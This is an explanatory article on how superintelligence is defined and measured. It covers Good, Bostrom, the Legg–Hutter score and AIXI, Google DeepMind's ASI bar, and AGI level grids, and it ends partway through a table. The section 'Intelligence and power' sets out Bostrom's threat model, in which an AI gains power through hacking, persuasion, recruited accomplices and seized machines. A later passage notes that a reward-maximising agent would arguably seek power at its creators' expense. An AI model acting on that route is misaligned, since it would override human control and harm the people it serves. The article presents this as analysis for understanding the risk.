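# Superintelligence: how it is defined, why it might matter as much as any technology, and how its success could be measured

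## What superintelligence means: Good's and Bostrom's definitions

Superintelligence means an intellect far beyond the human one. People who use the word nearly always mean a machine, hence the abbreviation ASI, for artificial superintelligence. Mathematicians were discussing the idea in the early 1960s, and companies such as Meta now say they intend to build it.

Arguments about superintelligence raise three questions: what a machine would have to do to count as superintelligent, how much its arrival would matter compared with, say, electricity or the printing press, and what would count as success. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answered the last question in an August 2026 essay, saying we should judge superintelligence by how much power it gives to individual people. The three questions are connected. Someone who pictures a program slightly better than a good office worker will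 rate the importance of superintelligence very differently from someone who pictures a mind that can outthink all of humanity, even if they agree on the facts.

### The wordings

Most later definitions of superintelligence derive from the one the British mathematician I. J. Good gave in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and argued that it would be the last invention people need ever make.

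The wording requires the machine to be far better at every activity than the best person at that activity. It must write far better novels than the best novelist and do far better chemistry than the best chemist. A machine that only wrote better novels than the best chemist and did better chemistry than the best novelist would not qualify.

That is still a lower bar than outperforming everyone working together. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) mentions in passing that it took about 400 engineers to produce a new computer chip. A machine could outperform each of those engineers and still take longer than the whole team. The outcome would depend on how large an advantage "far" implies and how many copies of the machine its owners can run.

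Good's "all" also cannot be quite literal. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, so no intellect can far surpass a careful human. Eliezer Yudkowsky solves this problem in *Superintelligent* (2016), an encyclopaedia entry he edited with others, by grading performance within a domain. A machine is subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman (better than all humans most of the time), strongly superhuman (better than all humans by a significant margin) or optimal (nothing could do better). A superintelligence is then either strongly superhuman or optimal in each cognitive domain.

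In 1998 Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and general wisdom among the fields, as well as creativity in science. The word "practically" means that a machine could be bad at a few things and still qualify. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do much worse than one brain at many things. For example, he pointed out that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

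The definition that writers now quote most is from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom called this tentative, and a chapter later he wrote that a superintelligence must "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in "many very general cognitive domains". The second version changes "virtually all" domains to "many very general" ones, and it also changes the human comparison. A machine far better than the typical lawyer but only equal to the best one might meet the first definition, if "humans" is read generously, but it would fail the second. Bostrom admitted that his definition was "still quite vague", and the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) picked up on this admission in a lecture on the dangers of AI.

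| Wording | Better than whom | In which domains | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | any one person, however clever | all intellectual activities | far |
| Bostrom, 1998 | the best human brains | practically every field | much |
| Bostrom, 2014, first version | humans | virtually all domains of interest | greatly |
| Bostrom, 2014, second version | the best current human minds | many very general domains | greatly |
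| Yudkowsky, 2016 | all humans | all cognitive domains | a significant margin, or optimal play |

All of these definitions require the machine to outperform humans by a wide margin across a wide range of domains, but none gives a number for the margin or lists the domains. The word "current" sets the early twenty-first century as the point of comparison. Bostrom remarks that the world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and that on this basis alone present-day humanity could look close to superintelligent to people of that time.

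### Faster, more numerous, or better

An intellect could beat ours in more than one way, and Bostrom distinguishes three forms.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but faster by several factors of ten. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation (software that copies the working structure of a particular brain) running on fast hardware. A year has about 8,766 hours, so a mind running 1,000 times faster than ours would do a year of round-the-clock thinking in about 8.77 hours. A 2,000-hour working year would take it two hours.

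Such speeds may be plausible. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at some two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. However, that ratio compares individual components, not whole minds. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says scientists have no agreed figure for how many transistors it takes to simulate a neuron "deciding" whether to fire. It guesses that the longest chain of sequential steps need not be much more than a thousand. That would still leave a speedup of about ten thousand, well above 1,000, although this estimate combines a guess with a rough ratio and assumes enough hardware to run all the neurons in parallel.

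*Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports an objection by the technology writer Kevin Kelly: even if a mind thought very fast, slower processes would soon limit its progress. Suppose thinking takes nine-tenths of the time in a research project and waiting for experiments takes the rest. Thinking 1,000 times faster would shorten the project by a factor of just under ten, because the experiments would take as long as before. A three-month trial would feel like 250 years to the fast mind. Kelly's objection doesn't change whether such a mind counts as superintelligent, but it limits what we can infer from its speed.

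A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system. Bostrom counts firms, countries and even humankind as such systems, so a collective superintelligence must outperform them as well as the best individual. He has changed his usage, and perhaps his mind, since 1998, and a large enough and well enough organised society of people could now qualify. His illustration is MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one Newton or Einstein appears per ten billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once.

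Readers have disputed that inference. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's page on this chapter, one participant objected that Europe had Newton in 1700 with fewer than 200 million people, and that its vastly larger scientific workforce since then has not produced proportionally more Newtons. By his own count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, arguing that it cannot absorb what it already produces. Others answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and one of them, who had worked on the material graphene, said each experiment he could publish had been far harder than the last. The first participant did not give the data behind his count, and another conceded that both explanations fit the facts. Under either explanation, 700,000 geniuses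 probably would not make 700,000 times as many discoveries, though MegaEarth could fall well short of that and still far outstrip us.

A quality superintelligence works no more slowly than a person's mind does, but it is "vastly qualitatively smarter". This is the hardest form of superintelligence to picture, so Bostrom explains it by comparing humans with other animals. Some elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than we do, and ants live in large, orderly societies, but none of them has complex language or makes long-range plans. The difference seems to lie in how our brains are wired. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us in intelligence as we are above chimpanzees, perhaps because it had a mental faculty that no human has, as useful to it as grammar is to us.

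The forms of superintelligence suit different work. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet, which one person working at ten times normal speed would do ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would save only a little time. Building a space shuttle can easily be divided among thousands of engineers, but Bostrom suggests that writing *In Search of Lost Time* could not be divided among a building full of hack writers. He thinks the distinction matters less in the long run, because any one of the forms could eventually develop the technology to create the others.

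### Chess programs, AGI, consciousness, goodness

A program can be unbeatable in one domain and useless in every other. Bostrom's example is Deep Fritz, a chess program "only smart within the narrow domain of chess". In *AI as IA*, Alexandre Erler and Vincent Müller (2025) add Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi, and note that Deep Blue is the narrower of the two. Both fall far short of the "virtually all domains" in Bostrom's definition. Writers who call such a system a superintelligence normally name the domain, as in "chess superintelligence" or "engineering superintelligence".

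Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, whereas a superintelligence greatly exceeds human ability across them. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that the literature often uses AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably. They reserve "ultraintelligence" for machines that can also improve their own design. Good didn't need this extra condition, because designing machines is one of the intellectual activities in which his machine already excels.

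AGI and superintelligence are closer than the two names suggest. An AGI exactly as able as a person would meet Bostrom's definition of a speed superintelligence if it ran a thousand times faster, without being any cleverer. Similarly, Good thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect at all, it was fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money.

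Neither definition requires consciousness. Bostrom left open in 1998, and again in 2014, whether a superintelligence would have subjective experience, while granting that the answer might matter greatly for moral questions. Good wondered whether a machine might feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it became obsolete, and he treated these as ethical problems that such machines would raise. Someone who is certain that no computer will ever feel anything can therefore still expect superintelligence and worry about it.

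The definitions do not require good values either. Bostrom warns against rolling every admirable trait into one idea of mental ability. He imagines an organisation of superbly coordinated knowledge workers that can run almost any business and invent almost any technology, but gets a few big questions wrong, neglects a danger to its own existence, and collapses. It would still count as a collective superintelligence. Bostrom had included "general wisdom" in his list of fields in 1998, but by 2014 he allowed that a collective superintelligence could lack it. Good also recognised that an ultraintelligent machine might do harm. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and proposed valuing the machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes", or £10<sup>17</sup>, though he added that "the sign is uncertain".

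### Is there a scale to be far along?

All these definitions describe an intellect that surpasses humans, and some critics think such comparisons rest on a mistake. Kelly argued in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of nuts, which few people could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are cleverer than people, or that the question of which is cleverer has an answer. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued the same year in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that intelligence exists only relative to some set of problems. A human mind is specialised in the problem of being human, and much of what it can do comes from the body, tools and civilisation around it.

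In *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), his review of Bostrom's book, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence had made the related complaint that Bostrom never defines intelligence. Lawrence defined it as using information to take decisions that save energy "in pursuit of a given task". Under this definition, the ranking of systems by intelligence may change with the task.

The critics seem right that there is no single scale of intelligence, but the definitions don't need one. Suppose we score a person and a machine on three skills, and the person gets 5, 2 and 4 while the machine gets 50, 30 and 45. The machine is ahead on all three, so we can rank it higher without deciding how much a point of mathematics is worth in points of tact. We can't rank a squirrel and a human this way because each is better at something, but a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at nearly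 everything. Chollet's point about specialisation even helps the definitions, because the comparison uses tasks humans care about, so the machine has to beat us at the things we specialise in.

Bostrom handles the matter in much this spirit. Suppose, he says, that we somehow learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455. We would have no idea what it could do. It might just be a bundle of tricks for solving IQ tests. He prefers to ask whether a system excels at particular tasks that matter, and lists six: improving intelligence itself, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economically productive work. (Other researchers have tried to build a formal score of intelligence that covers machines as well as people.)

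Even with this reply, someone still has to say what the domains are in "virtually all domains." Suppose a machine far surpasses us at ninety-five tasks on a list of a hundred and is hopeless at the other five. If those five are minor party games, few people would deny that it is superintelligent. If they include noticing that a plan has gone wrong, the answer is much less clear. Counting tasks will not settle it, because another author might have divided the same work into fifty. "Greatly" is similarly hard to apply within a domain. We can say that one program runs ten times faster than another, but it is harder to say what would make one poem ten times better than another. So the definition is clear for a machine that far surpasses us in every domain and unclear for one with gaps, and the first candidates may well have gaps.

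Chollet's remark about civilisation also matters for comparing machines with people. People do their best work with libraries, instruments and colleagues. Experts rarely work without any of these, so outperforming one who does would not show that a machine can outperform experts under normal conditions.

### Intelligence and power

Working something out and making it happen are different abilities, and "power" has two senses that are easy to confuse. *Power to* is a person's ability to bring about what they want, such as crossing a river, reading a contract or getting over an illness. *Power over* is the ability to determine what other people do or get, as when an employer sets the staff's hours. A vaccine gives millions of people more power to stay healthy without giving anyone power over them. Software that predicts how people behave might help its user keep to a diet (power to) or help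 a shop steer its customers (power over).

Suppose a superintelligence works out, in one afternoon, a molecule that would stop a certain cancer. Before the molecule can help patients, somebody has to pay for a laboratory and materials, somebody has to give the system access to equipment and medical records or carry out its instructions by hand, and a regulator has to permit a trial. Where the goals of different parties conflict, an agent's control over the future depends, as Bostrom says, on its abilities and resources and also on how these compare with those of its rivals.

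*Superintelligence 8* cites a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that Bostrom simply assumes that a large gain in intelligence would bring a correspondingly large gain in power. But Bostrom does argue for this link. He says a system could use its intelligence to get the resources it lacks. A system good at business could earn money and buy computers, one good at persuasion could recruit people, and one good at hacking could take over machines. "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands", he writes, and he thinks that one pliable human accomplice would probably be enough to carry out its physical tasks.

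That describes a route from intelligence to power. Clever humans already take each of its steps, and other people can resist along the way. Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence would probably reshape the Earth's resources to suit its own goals if it had no intellectual equals and people had not put effective safety measures in place beforehand. Without these conditions, the outcome depends on who controls the money, the data centres and the permissions, which the definition of superintelligence does not cover. The definition also leaves open whether the machine, the company that runs it, or the people who use it would gain the power.

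## Intelligence as a score over all environments: Legg, Hutter and Google DeepMind

Bostrom's definition doesn't specify which domains count or how large a lead "greatly" requires. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided both questions by including all domains and giving every agent a number. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed each part of that phrase mathematically. Legg later co-founded the company that is now Google DeepMind. A 2026 report on superintelligence from that company, which both men helped write, still uses their formula as its theoretical basis.

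### The formula

An agent is anything that takes actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. After each action the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

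Legg and Hutter use rewards to convey goals because they can't assume that an agent understands language. A dog trainer, for example, can't explain the purpose of a trick to a dog, but can convey the goal with well-timed treats.

An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. Legg and Hutter require that the total reward in any environment never exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each thing the environment might do next, so computable environments can involve chance. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a short program can print a zero a trillion times, whereas a typical random string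 of that length has a large K because no much shorter program can print it.

Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so simpler environments count for more. Some bias of this kind is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter's main reason, though, is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, but the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. We think 10 is the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler, and the weights ensure that an agent that reasons this way does well on average.

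The weighting is also a reply to critics who cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that no method beats any other when all problems count equally, but this score gives some problems more weight than others.

An environment's complexity does not determine its difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with very intricate behaviour that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. It has a low weight because it is complex, but an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score in it.

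### How the ranking can flip

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with K equal to 1, 2 and 3. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist earns the full reward in A and nothing elsewhere. A generalist earns 0.3 in A and 0.9 in both B and C.

| | Weight in the first language | Weight in the second language | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.3 |
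| Environment B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Environment C | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Score in the first language** | | | 0.5 | 0.4875 |
| **Score in the second language** | | | 0.125 | 0.7125 |

In the first language, the specialist wins narrowly because the one environment it does well in has the most weight. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a second language, A might take three bits to describe and C only one, and the generalist would then win by a wide margin even though neither agent has changed.

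Legg and Hutter say that the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue is useless at everything else. They rank it below a crude program that records which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one. But in a programming language with chess as a built-in command, chess would have one of the shortest descriptions, and Deep Blue might outscore the crude program.

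Any general-purpose language can run programs written in any other if we add an interpreter, so changing the language changes K by at most the length of that interpreter. This is the usual argument that the choice of language hardly matters, and it works for a file of a billion bits, where an extra hundred make little difference. It is much less reassuring here because K is in the exponent. In the toy case, two bits changed A's weight by a factor of four, and a hundred bits could change a weight by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>.

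### AIXI, the agent with the top score

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with the same 2<sup>−K</sup> weights. After each observation, it raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. It then works out the expected reward of every possible course of action across all the remaining hypotheses and takes the first step of the best one.

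AIXI performs best on average, but it can still do badly in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Answering "yes" wins each of the first twelve notes, so a sensible player says yes to the thirteenth, and the stranger shoots them. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might have said no and survived. Legg and Hutter want their measure to favour the sensible player, because intelligence means choosing what is most likely to work given what one knows.

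Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact score. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that does a job, we have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. So even when we find a short description of an environment, we can't in general prove that it's the shortest. And even if we knew every value of K, we couldn't in practice work through every possible future.

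AIXI and the intelligence score can both be approximated, up to a point. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that no program can produce a series of guesses that always eventually settles on AIXI's exact choice of action. Such a program does exist for an agent whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of AIXI's, however small, but it never signals that its guesses have settled. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by running an agent through a large random sample of environments and weighting each result by program length. Legg and Joel Veness first attempted to turn this into a usable test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

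The score depends only on what an agent does. A huge look-up table of stored responses would count as highly intelligent if it earned enough reward, and Legg and Hutter accept this. They argue that the score already reflects consciousness and understanding if these affect performance, and that these properties are otherwise irrelevant to building capable machines.

### Rigging the weights

The full measure is no steadier than the toy case, which has only three environments and a convenient swap. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, there is a language in which it scores almost as high as any agent can. They also proved, under the title "Some AIXIs are Stupid", that an AIXI built with one language can score close to the minimum when measured with another.

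Their main construction takes an arbitrary rule, such as "do nothing", and adjusts the language so that a short program describes a world in which breaking the rule ends all reward forever. For example, we can set the weights so that AIXI gives this world a probability of 10/11. Breaking the rule then has an expected reward of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so AIXI does nothing as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.1 from doing nothing. It never discovers its mistake, because an agent that always obeys the rule can't tell whether the punishment exists. With a different rule, AIXI could keep getting two-thirds of its predictions wrong in a game where flipping a coin would get half of them right.

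A predictor that only observes a sequence doesn't have this problem. It keeps receiving data whatever it believes, so a bad choice of language causes only a limited number of extra errors. An agent that acts, however, sees only the results of what it tries. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that researchers can ease the problem by making the agent explore more, for instance by having it pick a hypothesis at random and act for a while as if it were true. But exploration can use a lot of resources or be dangerous, and while it may improve the agent, it doesn't help us choose a language for scoring agents.

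Leike and Hutter concluded that the score is "entirely subjective". In 2007, Legg and Hutter had admitted that rankings could change with the language, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the language was simple. Leike and Hutter agree that their rigged languages are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a language natural. The physicist Markus Müller tried to answer this mathematically and found that his method had no solution.

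If we required a language to be easy to translate into and out of some ordinary one, we would still have to decide which language is ordinary, and the requirement might not exclude much. In the example above, programs from the original language need at most four extra bits to run in the rigged one. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends partly on the length of the rule, and "do nothing" is a very short rule.

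So the formula does not solve the problem of choosing domains in Bostrom's definition, because whoever picks the language decides how much each domain counts. Once the language is chosen, the scores are definite, as exam marks are once the examiners have agreed how many points each question is worth.

### Can one number stand for success?

The formula also assumes that a single reward can represent any goal. This assumption became controversial in 2021, when David Silver and three colleagues argued in *Reward is Enough* that maximising reward is sufficient to account for all intelligence, natural and artificial. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that one number can't capture some kinds of intelligent behaviour, and that building general AI around one would be unsafe. They prefer to keep several rewards separate. For example, a doctor might have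 to choose between a treatment that adds ten years of life with a lot of pain and one that adds six comfortable years. To score that choice with one number, somebody has to decide beforehand how many years of life comfort is worth.

*Reward is not enough* (2022) cites a proof that a reward that depends only on the current situation cannot express some desirable tasks. Legg and Hutter allow the reward to depend on everything that has happened so far, so the proof doesn't apply to their definition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) rates reward maximisation among the simplest definitions of intelligence, but objects that it is biased towards selfishness and short-sightedness and that rewards are hard to specify in practice.

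I. J. Good's worry about a machine that might do harm suggests a more serious problem with using the formula to measure superintelligence. Leike and Hutter describe a "twin sister" of AIXI that makes exactly the same calculations but tries to get as little reward as possible, which they note is just as hard as getting as much as possible. The twin is as good at achieving its goal as AIXI, yet it has the lowest score of any agent. The formula therefore measures ability combined with the goal of getting the reward on offer. A brilliant machine with other goals could score badly, though by Bostrom's definition it might well be superintelligent.

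One response is to replace reward with something more general. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to agents that pursue other goals, expressed as a utility function over what they experience. The motivation was partly safety, since an AIXI that maximises reward would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose. Even with this extension, we would have to know an agent's goal before we could judge how well it pursued it.

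### Google DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026, since revised) places three kinds of system on a single continuum. An AGI performs at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. An ASI outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. Universal AI, meaning AIXI, is the theoretical end point, which increasingly powerful ASIs could approach but never reach.

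This bar is well above "the best current human minds", which Bostrom used in one of his definitions. The human team can draw on the whole population and be whatever size suits the task. It can be a single person for work like Proust's novel, which a larger group would do worse.

Under this definition, the group is roughly tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. An ASI should reliably beat them and finish at least ten times sooner. Twenty thousand experts would put in 200,000 years of work in total, while the ASI would have at most one year. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, so that the bar doesn't rise as human tools improve. Otherwise, they could in principle spend the decade building a superintelligence and then use it to solve the problem.

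Genewein and colleagues considered a different definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference to its performance. They rejected it because it is harder to meet than their own, perhaps much harder, and because they thought it would encourage readers to forget that people would still have to direct such a system towards results they found worthwhile. They don't name a machine that only equals human experts in every field, which would fall between their AGI and their ASI.

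By this standard, even "minimal" AGI may not exist yet. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently declared AGI achieved, but Legg said in September 2026 that this was premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He gave "minimal" AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028.

*From AGI to ASI* describes four routes from AGI to ASI: larger models with more data and computing power, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AI agents, and AI systems that help to improve AI. Because the paper counts millions of copies working together as one ASI, the group route may not require individual agents to be more intelligent. According to a Russian news report, *Что будет после AGI* (2026), lead author Tim Genewein wrote in an essay that running AGI-level agents faster and in greater numbers might be enough for some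 forms of superintelligence, although scale alone would not guarantee every ability required.

### Advantages that grow with computing power

A machine that matched one person would still be far from outperforming a whole research field. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that might help close the gap, all of which increase as computers improve.

| Advantage | What it allows |
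|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds |
| Processing speed | Thinking faster, or along many lines at once |
| Memory | Keeping far more in mind than a person can, and memorising large parts of the internet |
| Independence from particular hardware | Moving to a better computer, perhaps without stopping |
| Exact copying | Making, pausing and restoring copies, including everything they have learned |
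| Sharing experience | Passing on what one copy has learned to the others directly |

Copying may matter most when machines compete with organisations. Better computers help people too, but nobody can copy a person's experience, so a company that needs another thousand specialists has to find people who have each trained for years. The owner of one trained machine could make a thousand copies as soon as the computers were available, and each copy would start with the original's experience.

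Digital systems also have disadvantages. Brains may be more energy-efficient, because analogue computation can in principle use less power than digital. Shared experience has limits, because a recording of what another agent did may not be enough to teach an agent to make good decisions itself.

Neil Lawrence, who reviewed Bostrom's book, has argued that people think in deep abstractions because they communicate slowly. They can say very little of what they know, so they have to compress it and model what other people are thinking. A machine that can transmit everything might never learn to do this. Genewein and colleagues answer that models trained on human writing seem able to reason with human concepts to some degree, but leave open whether that is enough.

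They also stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Signals can't travel faster than light, and some experiments can't be sped up, as Kevin Kelly also argued.

### How much work does the formula do?

Genewein and colleagues say their use of the Legg–Hutter score is "not literal". They use it to support the idea of a continuum of intelligence, with AGI some way along, ASI further on and AIXI at the end. They care less about exactly where the thresholds fall than about a significant difference in score between AGI and ASI.

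Even if someone could compute the score, it would be hard to use literally because nobody knows where people are on the scale, as Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from our own senses, so they wondered whether some learning algorithms might already score about as well as a person across all computable environments.

The weights may also hide the difference between AGI and ASI. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that nearly all environments have a K above 100, yet those with a K of 100 or less determine almost the whole score. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text. Short programs can generate some complicated worlds, but a description of a particular hospital or court case would surely need more than twelve characters. A machine could therefore outperform a whole field of medicine and barely raise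 its score.

The report suggests that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of present and future human interest. However, a strict limit would remove many of the guarantees that make AIXI attractive, and someone would have to specify which tasks qualify.

The theory may be more useful as a guide to how today's AI systems could develop. AIXI combines a very good predictor with a planner. Genewein and colleagues argue that a large model trained to predict text from across the internet can be seen as a limited approximation of that predictor, and that adding search and planning brings the model closer to AIXI. They conclude that current methods might reach ASI without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and note that today's models still have trouble learning continually, handling very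 long tasks and planning reliably.

AIXI considers only computable environments. Because it is not itself computable, it can't reason about a world that contains itself or another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the framework to agents that are part of the world they reason about, and to groups of such agents.

In practice, the definition of ASI in *From AGI to ASI* rests on the comparison with experts. This is easier to picture than a sum over infinitely many environments and, unlike Bostrom's definition, gives some idea of how far ASI must surpass humans. But nobody is going to have twenty thousand scientists work for ten years with the computers of 2010, so someone has to estimate what they would have achieved. That estimate must assume they were well coordinated, which large organisations often are not. If a machine solved a problem that a large field had failed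 to solve for decades, we could reasonably say that it had passed the test on that problem, but to meet the definition it would have to do the same on virtually all the others.

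## Levels and thresholds: could a test show that superintelligence has arrived?

Testers can't use the Legg–Hutter score or Google DeepMind's imagined contest with experts. A practical test needs tasks that testers can set and a result that counts as a pass. Researchers have suggested ranking AI systems by the share of people they outperform, scoring them in ten areas of human thinking, and having them compete against teams of experts.

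### Levels of performance

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems by performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it does that well). A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples, as of 2023 |
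|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
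| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold | none; this would be superintelligence |

From the Competent level up, systems are compared only with adults who have the relevant skill. Suppose 1,000 adults can translate from Finnish into English. A Competent system translates at least as well as 500 of them, an Expert system at least as well as 900, and a Virtuoso system at least as well as 990. A Superhuman system translates better than all 1,000.

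The chess engine Stockfish is superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, so the group called them "Emerging AGI".

Today's best general models are much stronger than the ChatGPT of 2023, but they may still belong on the same level. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean the grid's Competent AGI, and they describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. If they are right, the grid puts the 2023 ChatGPT in the same cell as a system that can prove new theorems. This is partly because the grid has only two columns. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), criticised the grid for treating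 generality as all or nothing and proposed five levels of generality instead.

The top level doesn't require a machine to beat people by any particular margin. A machine slightly better than the best person at a wide range of tasks would qualify, although Bostrom's definition requires it to be greatly better and Google DeepMind's requires it to beat large groups of people. Percentiles can't express a margin at this level, because a system that beats everyone is already at the top of the scale.

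Showing that a machine beats everyone would also be hard. Suppose it translates better than 97 per cent of translators. If testers compared it with 100 translators chosen at random, it would still beat them all about one time in twenty (0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.048) and look superhuman. To rule this out, testers would have to find the best people and get them to take part. That is easy in chess, where players are ranked, but much harder in negotiation or running a school.

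Morris and colleagues did not specify a benchmark's tasks, how many of them a system must pass, or whether some, such as learning, should be compulsory. They expected the required share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people have gaps too. They also wanted testers to keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. Under these rules, a claim that a system qualifies is much easier to refute than to confirm. Failing several ordinary tasks that people can do shows that the system falls short, whereas passing many tasks only makes an important failure less likely.

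Google DeepMind researchers have since published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which lists the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. That list could help testers choose tasks, but a superintelligence has to do more than match humans.

### A score out of a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems out of 100. It defines an AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To choose which abilities to test, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on test results. They used it to define ten domains, worth ten points each, and scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

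| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip using only direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
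| Storing long-term memories | Recall an address someone mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
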